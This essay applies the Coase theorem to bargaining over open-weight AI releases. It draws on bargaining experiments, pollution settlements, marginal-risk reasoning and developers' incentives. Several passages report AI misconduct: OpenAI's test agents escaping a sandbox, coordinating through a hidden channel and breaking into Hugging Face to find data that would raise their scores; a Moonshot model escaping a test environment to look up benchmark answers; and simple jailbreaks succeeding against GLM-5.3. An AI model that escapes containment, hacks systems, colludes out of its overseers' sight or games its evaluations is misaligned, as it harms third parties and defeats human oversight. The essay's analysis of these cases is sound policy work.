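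The gap may also depend on how the right is protected. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Forest Jourden (1998), cited in Medema's appendix, observed it only when a property rule protected the right, not when a liability rule did. Perhaps people feel less attached to something that others may take for a set price. If the finding holds for harm from AI, court-set damages would avoid one obstacle that a public right of refusal creates.

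McAdams describes a laboratory experiment that showed a problem with damages. Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter asked people to choose how much to spend on avoiding an accident. Strict liability and negligence should in theory have led them to take the same care, but people under strict liability took too much care at first and then too little, while those under negligence came closer to the right amount. This gives some support to Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence, although the subjects were individuals making small choices, unlike a developer with lawyers and actuaries.

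### From 20 students to 10 million people

McAdams's main criticism is that the experiments start too late, after the experimenters have found the parties, brought them together and invited them to bargain. Outside the laboratory, the neighbour of a noisy kennel may never think of offering the owner money, and pretending not to want a meeting is a bargaining tactic. Medema compares the laboratory results with Ward Farnsworth's (1999) study of 20 American nuisance lawsuits in which bargaining looked easy. The lawyers said that nobody in any of these cases tried to strike a deal after the judgment, and they blamed bitterness between the parties and an unwillingness to trade such rights for cash.

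The students also had their agreements enforced for them. *The Political Coase Theorem*, an experiment on bargaining over policy, found that outcomes generally improved when players had more ways to commit themselves. A developer's promise to keep a model closed would have to hold for years, and the public would struggle to check it.

Clear legal rights may matter less than the Coase theorem suggests. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) found that removing secure rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. This finding is relevant while the law on released models is unsettled, but the bargains it studied involved two people and one object.

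The largest group in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments had 20 people, and a public of 10 million is 500,000 times larger. *Ten Isn't Large!* compared groups of ten with larger groups in a game that imitates a bank run, in which leaving money in the bank pays best if enough others do the same. When leaving it in was risky enough, the behaviour of groups of ten did not show how larger groups would behave, and theory had not predicted the difference.

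The students' own solution, choosing a representative, is the most promising one to scale up. If every 20 people sent one delegate, and every 20 delegates sent one of their own, 10 million people would need six layers to reach a single negotiator. The 19 students could watch their representative from across the room, but most of the public would never meet theirs. They would have to trust that each layer had passed on what they wanted and could collect from them the payments it had agreed to.

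## Real bargains between those who cause harm and those who suffer it

Hoffman and Spitzer's students could easily choose a delegate because they were all in one room. In real bargaining over pollution, bringing everyone together has usually been the hard part, and a company, a government or a charity has usually had to do it.

### How often it happens

Deryugina and colleagues looked for bargains over environmental harm and had trouble finding them. They used a broad definition that allowed a government to be one of the parties and payment to come after the damage. Even so, they concluded that such bargains have limited use outside relations between countries and mostly supplement regulation instead of replacing it.

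Nobody knows how many of these bargains take place, because a private deal leaves no public record unless a journalist finds it important or funny. The news did report that an obese airline passenger paid the man beside him $150 for part of his seat. It wouldn't normally report that a band gave brownies to a neighbour who kept calling the police about their practice.

Failed bargains leave even less evidence. If the people of a town consider paying a factory to fit filters but give up because nobody will contribute, there is no contract for a researcher to find. Researchers mostly learn of failures when the parties went to court or diplomats took part. Thirty recorded successes could therefore come from forty attempts or from four thousand. Large groups are also more likely than small ones to give up before anyone makes an offer, so the known cases probably overrepresent small groups and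 groups that already had someone to speak for them.

A completed deal shows only that both sides preferred it to no deal. Nobody can observe the efficient outcome, or what the same people would have done if the other side had held the right, so field cases can't test the invariance claim.

Oil fields provide the closest thing to a count of bargains that includes the failures. Companies that drill into the same reservoir each gain by pumping faster than the others, but they would do better if they agreed to slow down. The economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, whom Deryugina and colleagues cite, found that four or five companies could negotiate an agreement. Ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and more than twelve could not agree at all. These firms had a great deal of money at stake, yet they failed at a group size where students in a laboratory almost always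 succeeded. Private information contributed to the failures. If AI developers are at all similar, five might agree among themselves on who withholds what, as Friedman hopes, but fifteen probably would not.

Many disputes that look easy to settle end up in court. Deryugina and colleagues attribute much of this to unclear rights, because both sides believe the law favors them and neither will pay for what it thinks it already owns. The pairs in Bar-Gill and Engel's laboratory experiment bargained well without secure rights, but they had no lawyers telling them they would win.

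### A water company pays its farmers

Nitrate run-off from farms near the spring of Vittel, a mineral-water company now part of Nestlé, threatened the brand and the water's legal status as "mineral". The run-off was below the legal limit, so the farmers were entitled to continue, and zoning rules prevented anyone from converting the farmland to another use. Vittel therefore had to pay the farmers to reduce the run-off.

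Vittel bought some of the farms and negotiated separate long-term contracts with 26 farmers. Each received an upfront payment, an annual fee, subsidised labour and technical advice, and could graze animals on Vittel's land. In return, the farmers minimised their use of nitrogen fertiliser. Some farmers never signed. Nestlé has since protected other brands in a similar way, and its bargaining costs fell as it gained experience.

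The people who drank the water also had a stake, but nobody had to organize them because Vittel would have lost them as customers and so bargained in their place. The polluters were a large group of farmers, and this helped Vittel. An attempt to form a farmers' union failed because some farmers preferred to negotiate alone, and each new contract weakened the position of those who had not yet signed.

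If a public body paid several AI developers to hold back models, each contract would strengthen the bargaining position of those who had not yet signed. Vittel could do without the last few farmers because each field contributed only part of the nitrate, but a single AI developer that held out would undo most of the benefit by releasing a similar model. Payments to AI developers might also attract newcomers, whereas Vittel's could not attract many because farmland near a spring is limited.

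The annual fee is the part of the contract most worth copying. A public body that paid a developer by the year could stop paying once equally capable models were available anyway, so it would not have to decide at the start how long the restraint would be worth buying.

In 2016 the owners of apartments in a New York loft building jointly paid $11m for the air rights next door, meaning the right to build upwards there, so that a developer could not spoil their view. Each owner had an incentive to free-ride, but they shared a building, and those on higher floors paid more. A floor number is a rough public measure of how much view someone stands to lose, which makes it harder for an owner to claim not to care. No similar measure exists for a person's exposure to AI-assisted fraud. The threat to the view also came from a single plot, so one purchase ended it.

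### A power company buys a village

Cheshire, Ohio, lay close to the coal-fired Gavin power plant. After complaints that the plant's fly ash endangered health, its owner, the utility American Electric Power, bought all 90 of the village's houses in 2002 at well above their market value, and all 221 residents left. The lawyers negotiating for the town had threatened a lawsuit, but nobody filed one.

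That threat mattered because American nuisance law protects people's use of their property against unreasonable interference, which gave the residents a fair chance of winning. Deryugina and colleagues think that in all but one of their cases where the polluter paid, it did so to avoid a court order. Dow Chemicals bought out the residents of Morrisonville, Louisiana, under threat of a lawsuit over chemicals in their drinking water, and the town was empty by 1993. Severonickel, a Russian smelter, pays a nearby nature reserve $300,000 a year under the settlement of a case it would probably have lost.

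In Cheshire, the lawyers represented 221 people as a group, and the company did the work of reaching every household. The company was also the only buyer, which gave it power over the price, so the deal may not have been efficient. People who lived further downwind had no part in the deal.

The power company moved 90 households away instead of eliminating the ash from its plant. Coase would not have objected in principle, since moving them may well have cost less than cleaning up the plant. But people exposed to a released AI model have nowhere to move to. Their lawyers would also struggle to make a credible threat to sue, because a victim often can't prove which model an attacker used. The polluter-pays rule seems to produce bargains when the polluter expects to lose in court, and a developer of open weights has less reason to expect that than a power company whose pollution comes from a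 visible chimney.

### Governments as bargainers

Where the harm spreads further, governments have usually done the bargaining. In the early 1970s a French state-owned mine, Mines de Potasse d'Alsace, was the largest single source of chlorides in the Rhine, at 30–40% of the total. The salt damaged farming and drinking-water supplies downstream. In 1972 four governments agreed to compensate the mine for the profit it would lose by dumping less. The Netherlands, which suffered the damage, paid 34% of the cost, France and Germany paid 30% each, and Switzerland paid 6%. German and Swiss companies were dumping chlorides too, and their governments preferred paying the French mine to making their own firms cut back.

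The four governments revised the deal in 1991. They moved a quarter of the money to water purification in the Netherlands, which had become economical, and the polluting countries took on 91% of the cost of reducing emissions. The negotiations were so bad-tempered that the Dutch at one point recalled their ambassador from France. Still, the governments could revise the terms after nineteen years because the mine could change how much it dumped. The release of a model's weights can't be undone, so the parties could afterwards renegotiate only the payments.

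Negotiations between governments can also fail. Finland, with Swedish and Norwegian support, spent a decade trying to get smelters in Karelia and on the Kola Peninsula to cut their sulphur emissions, without success. Post-Soviet Russia was in chaos, and contracts there were hard to write and enforce. A foreign developer's promise never to publish a model's weights would be even harder to enforce, because sulphur emissions can at least be measured.

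A government can also overcome free-riding by making payment compulsory. The city council of Santa Maria, California, taxed the residents near a foul-smelling feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it. Theory suggests the same remedy for case A under pollutee pays, but for 10 million people instead of a neighbourhood.

A public body can hold the right and bargain over it, as happens with American wetlands. The Clean Water Act of 1972 let the Army Corps of Engineers block building projects that would damage wetlands. The Corps can't accept money for its consent, so it asks for wetland work instead. Between 1993 and 2000 it permitted damage to some 24,000 acres, and in return developers spent more than $1 billion creating, restoring, improving or protecting about 42,000 acres elsewhere. An agency with a similar veto over open-weight releases could ask an AI developer to pay for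 defences, such as repairing widely used software, instead of sending each person a few dollars. It would then have to judge whether the defences made up for the harm, which would be difficult because prevented break-ins are much harder to count than acres of wetland.

| Bargain | Who paid | Who acted for the many |
|---|---|---|
| **Vittel** | Pollutee | The company, whose customers drank the water |
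| **New York loft** | Pollutee | The apartment owners themselves |
| **Santa Maria feedlot** | Pollutee | The city council, through a tax |
| **Cheshire** | Polluter | Lawyers for the town |
| **US wetlands** | Polluter, in kind | The Army Corps of Engineers |
| **Rhine chlorides** | Both | Four national governments |

Only the New York owners bargained without an outside representative, and they were few enough to live in one building. Outside representatives have interests of their own. The Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity, has paid 33 Californian rice farmers to flood 10,000 acres for migrating birds. It chose them by reverse auction, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price. Everyone presumably gained, since they all took part willingly, but Deryugina and colleagues note that a charity in this position has power over both sides and may want something other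 than the efficient outcome.

### Rights that are cheap to trade

Libecap (2016), in *Coasean Bargaining to Address Environmental Externalities*, ranks resources by how much it costs to define and trade rights in them. The cost is low for land because it stays put and its boundaries are easy to see. Deals are also easier when the parties are alike, talk often and want similar things. The cost is high for global harms because nobody holds property rights to trade.

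Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can deny everyone else access to them, as a landowner can with land, which gives it some of the same advantages in bargaining. The people who would pay for restraint have none of these advantages because they are scattered, differ from one another, and mostly don't know they have anything to negotiate.

Where a bargain is possible, Libecap favours having the beneficiaries pay ("pollutee pays"). Farmers or fishers who are paid to cut back have a reason to keep to the agreement, whereas under polluter pays they bear a cost, may get nothing for it, and look for ways round the rule. A developer paid an annual fee to keep its model closed would likewise have a reason to comply. But this advantage applies only to developers that have already signed, and does nothing about those that enter the business to get paid.

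Libecap also objects to comparing actual bargaining with ideal government. Officials depend on industry for much of their information, they don't suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, and a well-organised lobby can secure favours that leave everyone else worse off. This is a fair warning about most of the representatives in the table, but it doesn't show that the public could do without them.

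Libecap's largest example is the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. A 1990 law capped total emissions from power plants and let electric utilities bargain over which of them would cut back, by trading permits under the cap. By one estimate, ordinary regulation would have cost more than three times as much for the same reduction. Libecap counts this as Coasian exchange, but politicians set the cap, and the people who breathed the sulphur dioxide did not trade anything.

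The market eventually collapsed. The law allowed the government to revoke or adjust permits without compensation, and from 2005 regulators began to control emissions more tightly in certain states. Utilities could no longer use about 12 million permits they had saved, and lost about $3 billion. With an open-weight release, the public would bear the risk instead, because revoking consent to the release would achieve very little.

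### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had a dispute that looked easy to settle by the standards of this subject. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and reached the internet, where they used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. No employee had directed the attack, and OpenAI didn't know about it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

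The harm came from closed models run by their developer, not from an open-weight release. The case is a useful contrast because it involved one known injurer and one known victim, who could contact each other directly.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made demands of OpenAI instead of suing it, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' full traces, the records of everything they had done, so that researchers could study them. He also wanted $100m of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences against hacking. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026), and no news outlet seems to have reported an agreement since.

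OpenAI published its own account in August. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted it had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and had let the evaluation continue. This gave outsiders some of the information Delangue had wanted them to have, but he had asked for the raw record, and an injurer that reports on itself chooses what to include.

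Perhaps there was no deal worth making, since two rich, well-informed parties should have been able to reach one. The break-in had already happened, so no payment could prevent it, and Delangue had little to offer in exchange. The residents of Cheshire could offer not to sue, but Delangue had made his demands without a lawsuit behind them, so his main source of pressure was OpenAI's concern for its reputation. Releasing the traces might also have shown rivals or criminals how the models worked.

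Both demands would have helped people other than Hugging Face, because Delangue, like the Army Corps, asked for payment in kind, to be spent on protection that others could share. But nobody had appointed him to ask on their behalf, and his company had its own interests as a host and long-standing advocate of open models. The people whose data or money might be at risk in the next attack had no say in what he asked for or whether $100m was too little.

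It isn't obvious what victims of AI harms would say about open weights. Hugging Face told reporters that it detected an intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model refused to help. The victim of one AI harm therefore also benefited from an earlier release, from which the model's developer probably earned nothing. If someone had paid that developer to withhold the weights, Hugging Face would have been worse off.

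Companies organised much faster than the public did. Within days, many signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, and dozens, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. They may be right about the benefits, but the difference in speed is roughly what Libecap's account of lobbying predicts, since millions of possible victims can't co-ordinate in a week as a few large firms can.

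### A lawsuit on behalf of everyone else

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST did not ask for damages, and Hugging Face was not a party to the suit.

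LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack, looking for data that would improve their test scores. It also alleges that OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers meant to block high-risk hacking. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds claims that the agents stole credentials and uploaded malicious files.

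LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and calls this an unfair business practice, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Tyler Whitmer, the group's founder, told Lotz he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

An injunction is Rule 1 in Calabresi and Melamed's scheme and should be a starting point for bargaining, but it is hard to see who would bargain here. The owner of a computer can give OpenAI permission to enter it, but LASST can't give permission for everybody else's computers. The non-profit bases its right to sue on the staff and money it says it had to divert to deal with the hack, rather than on the risk to millions of people.

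OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling seems to have been reported. The day before, Florida's attorney general had asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. An attorney general has a stronger claim than a non-profit to speak for the public, though here only for the public in Florida.

LASST and Delangue at least knew whom to approach, and OpenAI could count the agents from its records. Perrigo wrote in July that open models were widely thought to be three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. If a stranger carried out the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might have nobody to approach and no traces to request.

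## What open-weight releases show about the parties, the harms and the price

Hugging Face at least knew whom to contact, but the two sides of a bargain over an open-weight release would have to find each other. They would also have to agree roughly how much harm the release would do, write down what the developer will hold back, and have a way to enforce the agreement. Developers have now released enough open-weight models to check how often these conditions hold.

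The developers who could sell restraint are easy to identify because they put their names on their models. The timeline of key releases in Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) includes eight: Meta and OpenAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) in China. Amazon published the weights of a strong model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, bringing the total to nine. That is about twice as many as the four or five oil companies that could agree among themselves to pump more slowly. The people on the other side of the bargain are much harder to identify, and how much harder depends on the harm.

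### Who gets hurt, and by which model

Fake sexual images come closest to a harm with a known victim and a known model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators, each adapted to reproduce a particular person's likeness. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making a variant takes as few as 20 photographs and an openly released generator such as Stable Diffusion. A victim can often see from the download page whose weights the variant started from, but can't tell from a picture alone. The download count doesn't show how many pictures people made or how many women they hurt. Victims couldn't have bargained with the developer in advance because they didn't yet know that anyone would target them.

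Fraud victims know exactly how much they lost, but it is hard to trace those losses to a particular model. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6bn of reported losses to internet crime in 2024, a total that covers every method, with or without AI. A persuasive message doesn't show which model wrote it, and the fraudster may have used an open model, a closed one or none at all. There is therefore no figure for the share of fraud losses that open-weight models caused.

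The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks, though most of it measures what models can do rather than the harm people have suffered. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a test at the research group Epoch AI. Firefox's makers publish security fixes before the updates reach users, and a careful reader can work out the vulnerability from the fix. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 did this and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the browser has more than 200 million users, any of whom might have been a victim.

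The attacks took place in a controlled test. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a criminal would still have many steps to take. One attack copied files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page, but a criminal would have to set up the page and get people to visit it.

Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had written that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and that little seemed to have changed. Then critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed in a rush that people called "Black October", followed by a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October he largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous. That month is hard to interpret. Somebody who finds and discloses a flaw makes it possible to repair, so a rush of disclosures could mean that defenders are winning. Lambert cites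 nothing that ties the Binance theft to an open model, and hackers were stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges long before any of these models existed.

Anyone trying to price restraint that year would have had to choose between very different forecasts of the harm. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic with strong hacking skills. Lambert thought that even publishing its weights would have left the world more or less fine, with more break-ins but no collapse. In case A the parties only need to know whether the harm is above or below $60m, but they could not have learned even that from forecasts this far apart.

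### Marginal risk

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If H(S) is the expected harm when people have the set of tools S, then the marginal risk of model j is

H(S with j) − H(S)

The $100m of harm in case A depends on nothing similar being available. Suppose people have already downloaded a comparable open model that allows $90m of the same harm. A new release then adds only $10m. If the release is still worth $60m to its developer, it is the efficient choice, and paying the developer to withhold it would cost the public more than the harm it prevented.

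This is the right way to measure the harm of one decision, but it gives odd results when several developers have similar models. Suppose two developers each have a model that would do $100m of harm alone, and the two models together would do no more than that. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing if the other goes ahead. If both release on the same day, a court that charges each for its marginal harm will charge neither. If they release in turn, the first owes $100m and the second owes nothing. The liability for going first would deter both, as long as the court had power over both. Once a developer beyond the court's reach publishes a comparable model, that model becomes part of the baseline and every later release looks harmless. The public can lose a great deal through a series of releases that each add too little harm to be worth a lawsuit or a payment.

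The existing tools also include closed models, which are usually more capable. A criminal can rent one today but can't easily get it to help him. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own guarded models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in this result. But other testers also met little resistance from open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task and gave in after a few more attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the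 offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

An open model could also add harm by making attacks cheaper, even if it can't do anything new. One of AISI's exercises simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker can run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

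Open models also help to detect or stop attacks, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and this benefit has to be weighed against the harms. A closed model's refusals hinder criminals, but they will often hinder the people responding to an attack too. A proper estimate of marginal risk would subtract the help open models give defenders, but nobody seems to have published one for any of these models. The Firefox test also shows why Coase wanted to look at both sides of a harm. The attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Shortening that delay may well cost less than keeping a model off the market, and it would also stop attackers who use closed models.

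### What a developer would want for holding back

Most open-weight developers don't publish models for the sake of this year's sales. If the public decided that a release was worth preventing, the sales the developer would lose would therefore probably be a poor estimate of the price.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated what they are publishing for. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 on six counts, including the licence and the disclosure of training data, and counted how many outside developers built on the model each month. In their theory, a developer keeps opening a model up until a little more openness costs as much as it brings in:

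Y = φX₁ + νX₂

Y is the cost of a little more openness, mainly the help it gives to imitators. X₁ is the extra use that openness attracts now, and φ is the value of each extra user. X₂ is the improvement those users bring to the developer's next model, and ν is the value of that improvement.

The immediate return covered less than half of the cost. The rest has to come later, as outsiders' training recipes, bug reports and data contribute to the next generation of models. A hundred more outside developers were associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale where the median model scored 0.17. Qwen was the only one of the four main developers with a clearly positive short-run return.

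A payment that only replaced lost sales would be too small. It would also have to compensate the developer for a weaker next model, and only the developer has much idea what that is worth. The price also depends on what rivals do. If one developer holds back alone, outside developers will build on and improve a rival's model instead. If all of them held back, each would lose less, so buying restraint from one developer at a time is more expensive than buying it from all of them together.

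Nobody can convert these estimates into dollars. Jamison and Yu couldn't observe the cost of openness, so they inferred it from developers' choices, assuming each had chosen the most profitable option. A developer that published its weights out of conviction, or to please its government, would look the same in their data as one that expected a lot from its next model. Every model in the sample also already had public weights. The scores differ on things such as licences and data, so the study is better evidence about how far to open a released model than about whether to release one.

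One of its results is encouraging for a buyer. Openness attracted fewer additional users the better the model was. In the fitted equation, the effect of more openness on adoption is

6.453 − 14.923q

where q is the model's quality, and it reaches zero at about 0.43. Some of the best models in the sample scored higher than that. Jamison and Yu suggest that few outsiders have the hardware to run the strongest models themselves. (GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, by the account of Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*.) If that is right, the models the public would most want to keep closed may be the ones that developers gain least by opening.

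Moonshot's finances suggest how large a payment for withholding a model might need to be. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had annual recurring revenue of more than $200m and that investors valued it at over $20bn in May. That is about 100 times its revenue, so the valuation depends mostly on future growth, which its open models are supposed to support. If withholding one important model lowered the valuation by 5%, a made-up figure for illustration, the owners would want about $1bn, or five years' revenue. The true loss could be far lower, because Moonshot also sells access to its models and could keep doing so with the weights closed.

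### What users would lose

The developer's price leaves out users, who get most of the benefits the developer doesn't capture. The usual figure for what users could gain comes from the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. According to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article from MIT's business school, they studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between models, from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word) and open ones 23 cents, yet customers sent almost 80% of their tokens to closed models. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers would cut their spending by more than 70% if they moved to open models that were both cheaper and better than the ones they were using. In a world market of about $35bn, that saving would be roughly $25bn a year.

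This is a large sum, but it isn't the value of open models to society. It leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle himself thinks can be considerable. It extrapolates from a marketplace that accounts for about 1% of world spending and whose customers are unusually willing to switch. It also describes what users would save by behaving differently, and nobody had saved that money yet.

For applying the Coase theorem, a bigger problem is that much of the $1.86 is the closed developer's markup. When a customer switches, she saves the markup and the developer loses it, so the total of gains minus harms doesn't change. Only cheaper computing, better results and new uses count towards the efficient outcome. One can't say how much harm the $25bn would justify without knowing how much of it is markup.

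The $25bn also belongs to all open models together. If a developer withholds one, users fall back on the next best and lose only the difference. Marginal benefit shrinks with every close substitute, just as marginal risk does, and an argument that sets the total benefit of open models against the marginal risk of one release is comparing two different things. (So is the reverse argument, which is also common.)

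Many of those who would benefit are as scattered as the victims. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. If the law required the developer to buy the public's consent, and the developer's own gain was too small to cover the price, these people would have to contribute, but no one is going to collect money from the cassava farmers. Other users are large companies. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, built one of its agents with help from Moonshot's Kimi, and that DoorDash, the delivery company, gives Kimi its simpler work. Firms like these know which model they depend on, while very few victims know which model harmed them.

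### What a payment would buy

A payment to withhold a model's weights buys time only until someone else releases an equally capable open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how quickly that happens by finding, for each important open release, the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

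If the public had paid Moonshot to keep K3.1 Pro closed, people could still have downloaded Ergo. The best open model would have been set back by at most 84 days of closed progress (177 − 93), and by less if another Chinese model scored between the two.

Open models lag further behind in hacking. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the small difference between their results doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Public tests may also understate the lag. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers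 can't see in advance.

Suppose the $100m of harm in case A builds up evenly over a year, and a rival publishes an equally capable model after three months. Withholding the first model then prevents only $25m of harm. The developer's $60m need not shrink in proportion, because much of it may come from being first. If the price is still $60m, the public should let the release go ahead, although the same payment would have been worthwhile without a rival. If the public pays anyway, it will soon have to consider paying the rival too, as well as the newcomers that such payments attract.

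A delay can be worth more than this calculation suggests if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos, and every fix made by then prevented harm permanently. AISI likewise describes the lag as time to prepare. A public body might do better to pay a developer for a few months' delay and spend most of its budget on fixing vulnerabilities, as long as it had people ready to do the work.

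### Restraint without a buyer

Developers have sometimes held back without any known payment. The clearest case is Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments used to train the model further, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also trained a version without those cuts, so the effect is visible. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

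| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released** | **81.0%** |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score by 9.5 percentage points. But an attacker who wants the best of these models for hacking can download DeepSeek's instead, so the best score available to him fell by only about half as much, from 90.5% to 85.7%. Moonshot's released model also still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

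Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is in effect a promise about marginal risk, because it lets a developer publish any model that doesn't exceed the capability already available. The permitted level therefore rises whenever a less careful developer releases a more capable model. If every developer kept to such a rule, the hacking ability of open models would stop growing, but if one didn't, the others could match its releases without breaking their promise.

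Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but did not publish its weights until 28 August. Cornelißen reports that it held them back because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Those systems protect a service that Z.ai runs, but someone with their own copy of the model can leave them out. Fasano and colleagues ran their tests after all this work, and the simple techniques still succeeded most of the time.

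The two cases suggest which acts a contract could cover. A publication date is ideal because anyone can see whether the developer kept to it. A promise to remove skills is harder to write. The buyer can't inspect the training data, so it would have to specify a test and a maximum score, and the developer could train the model to do badly on that test while keeping the skills. Even an honest result applies only to the weights as published. Someone with the weights and a collection of hacking material can train the missing skill back in, so the developer can't guarantee what the model will be able to do a year later. The cost of this retraining can't be worked out from Moonshot's figures.

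Moonshot had reasons beyond goodwill to restrain itself, so its unpaid restraint doesn't show that the public needn't pay. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August its previous model had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Nobody outside the company knows how much each of these mattered. Moonshot may have made its cuts to head off something worse, much as American Electric Power bought out a village that had threatened to sue. If so, a public promise to pay for restraint could have been counterproductive, because a developer that expects payment has a reason to stop restraining itself for free.

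### More than 250 organisations on one side

More than 250 organisations signed the July 2026 letter against an American ban on open weights. Perrigo names Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories and says OpenAI and Google joined after publication. Mozilla's report, updated in September, records that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. It is unclear whether the letter was decisive, but officials must have known what the industry wanted.

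Free-riding didn't stop the signatories, partly because signing took little effort and partly because some of them had enough at stake to act whatever the rest did. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them. A few large beneficiaries can organise a benefit that also reaches the cassava farmers. The signatories asked the government to leave developers with the right to release, but they offered the public nothing in exchange for its exposure to harm, so they weren't bargaining. The theorem implies that this right affects only who pays whom, but the signatories evidently valued it.

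Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that he had never advocated a ban and wouldn't support one, but that governments should test every model above a certain capability, open or closed, before release. Such testing would suit many potential victims, but it would also suit a company whose competitors give away models, so Amodei is an awkward spokesman for those victims.

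No organization seems to represent the people harmed by open-weight releases in the way the signatories represent those who gain, though several do part of that job. Charities help people whose faces appear in fake sexual images, banks absorb some of the losses from fraud, and LASST has gone to court over hacking. AISI measures the danger but has no mandate to make deals on anybody's behalf. Each deals with one kind of harm, whatever its source, and none could give up the public's objections to a particular model in return for money.

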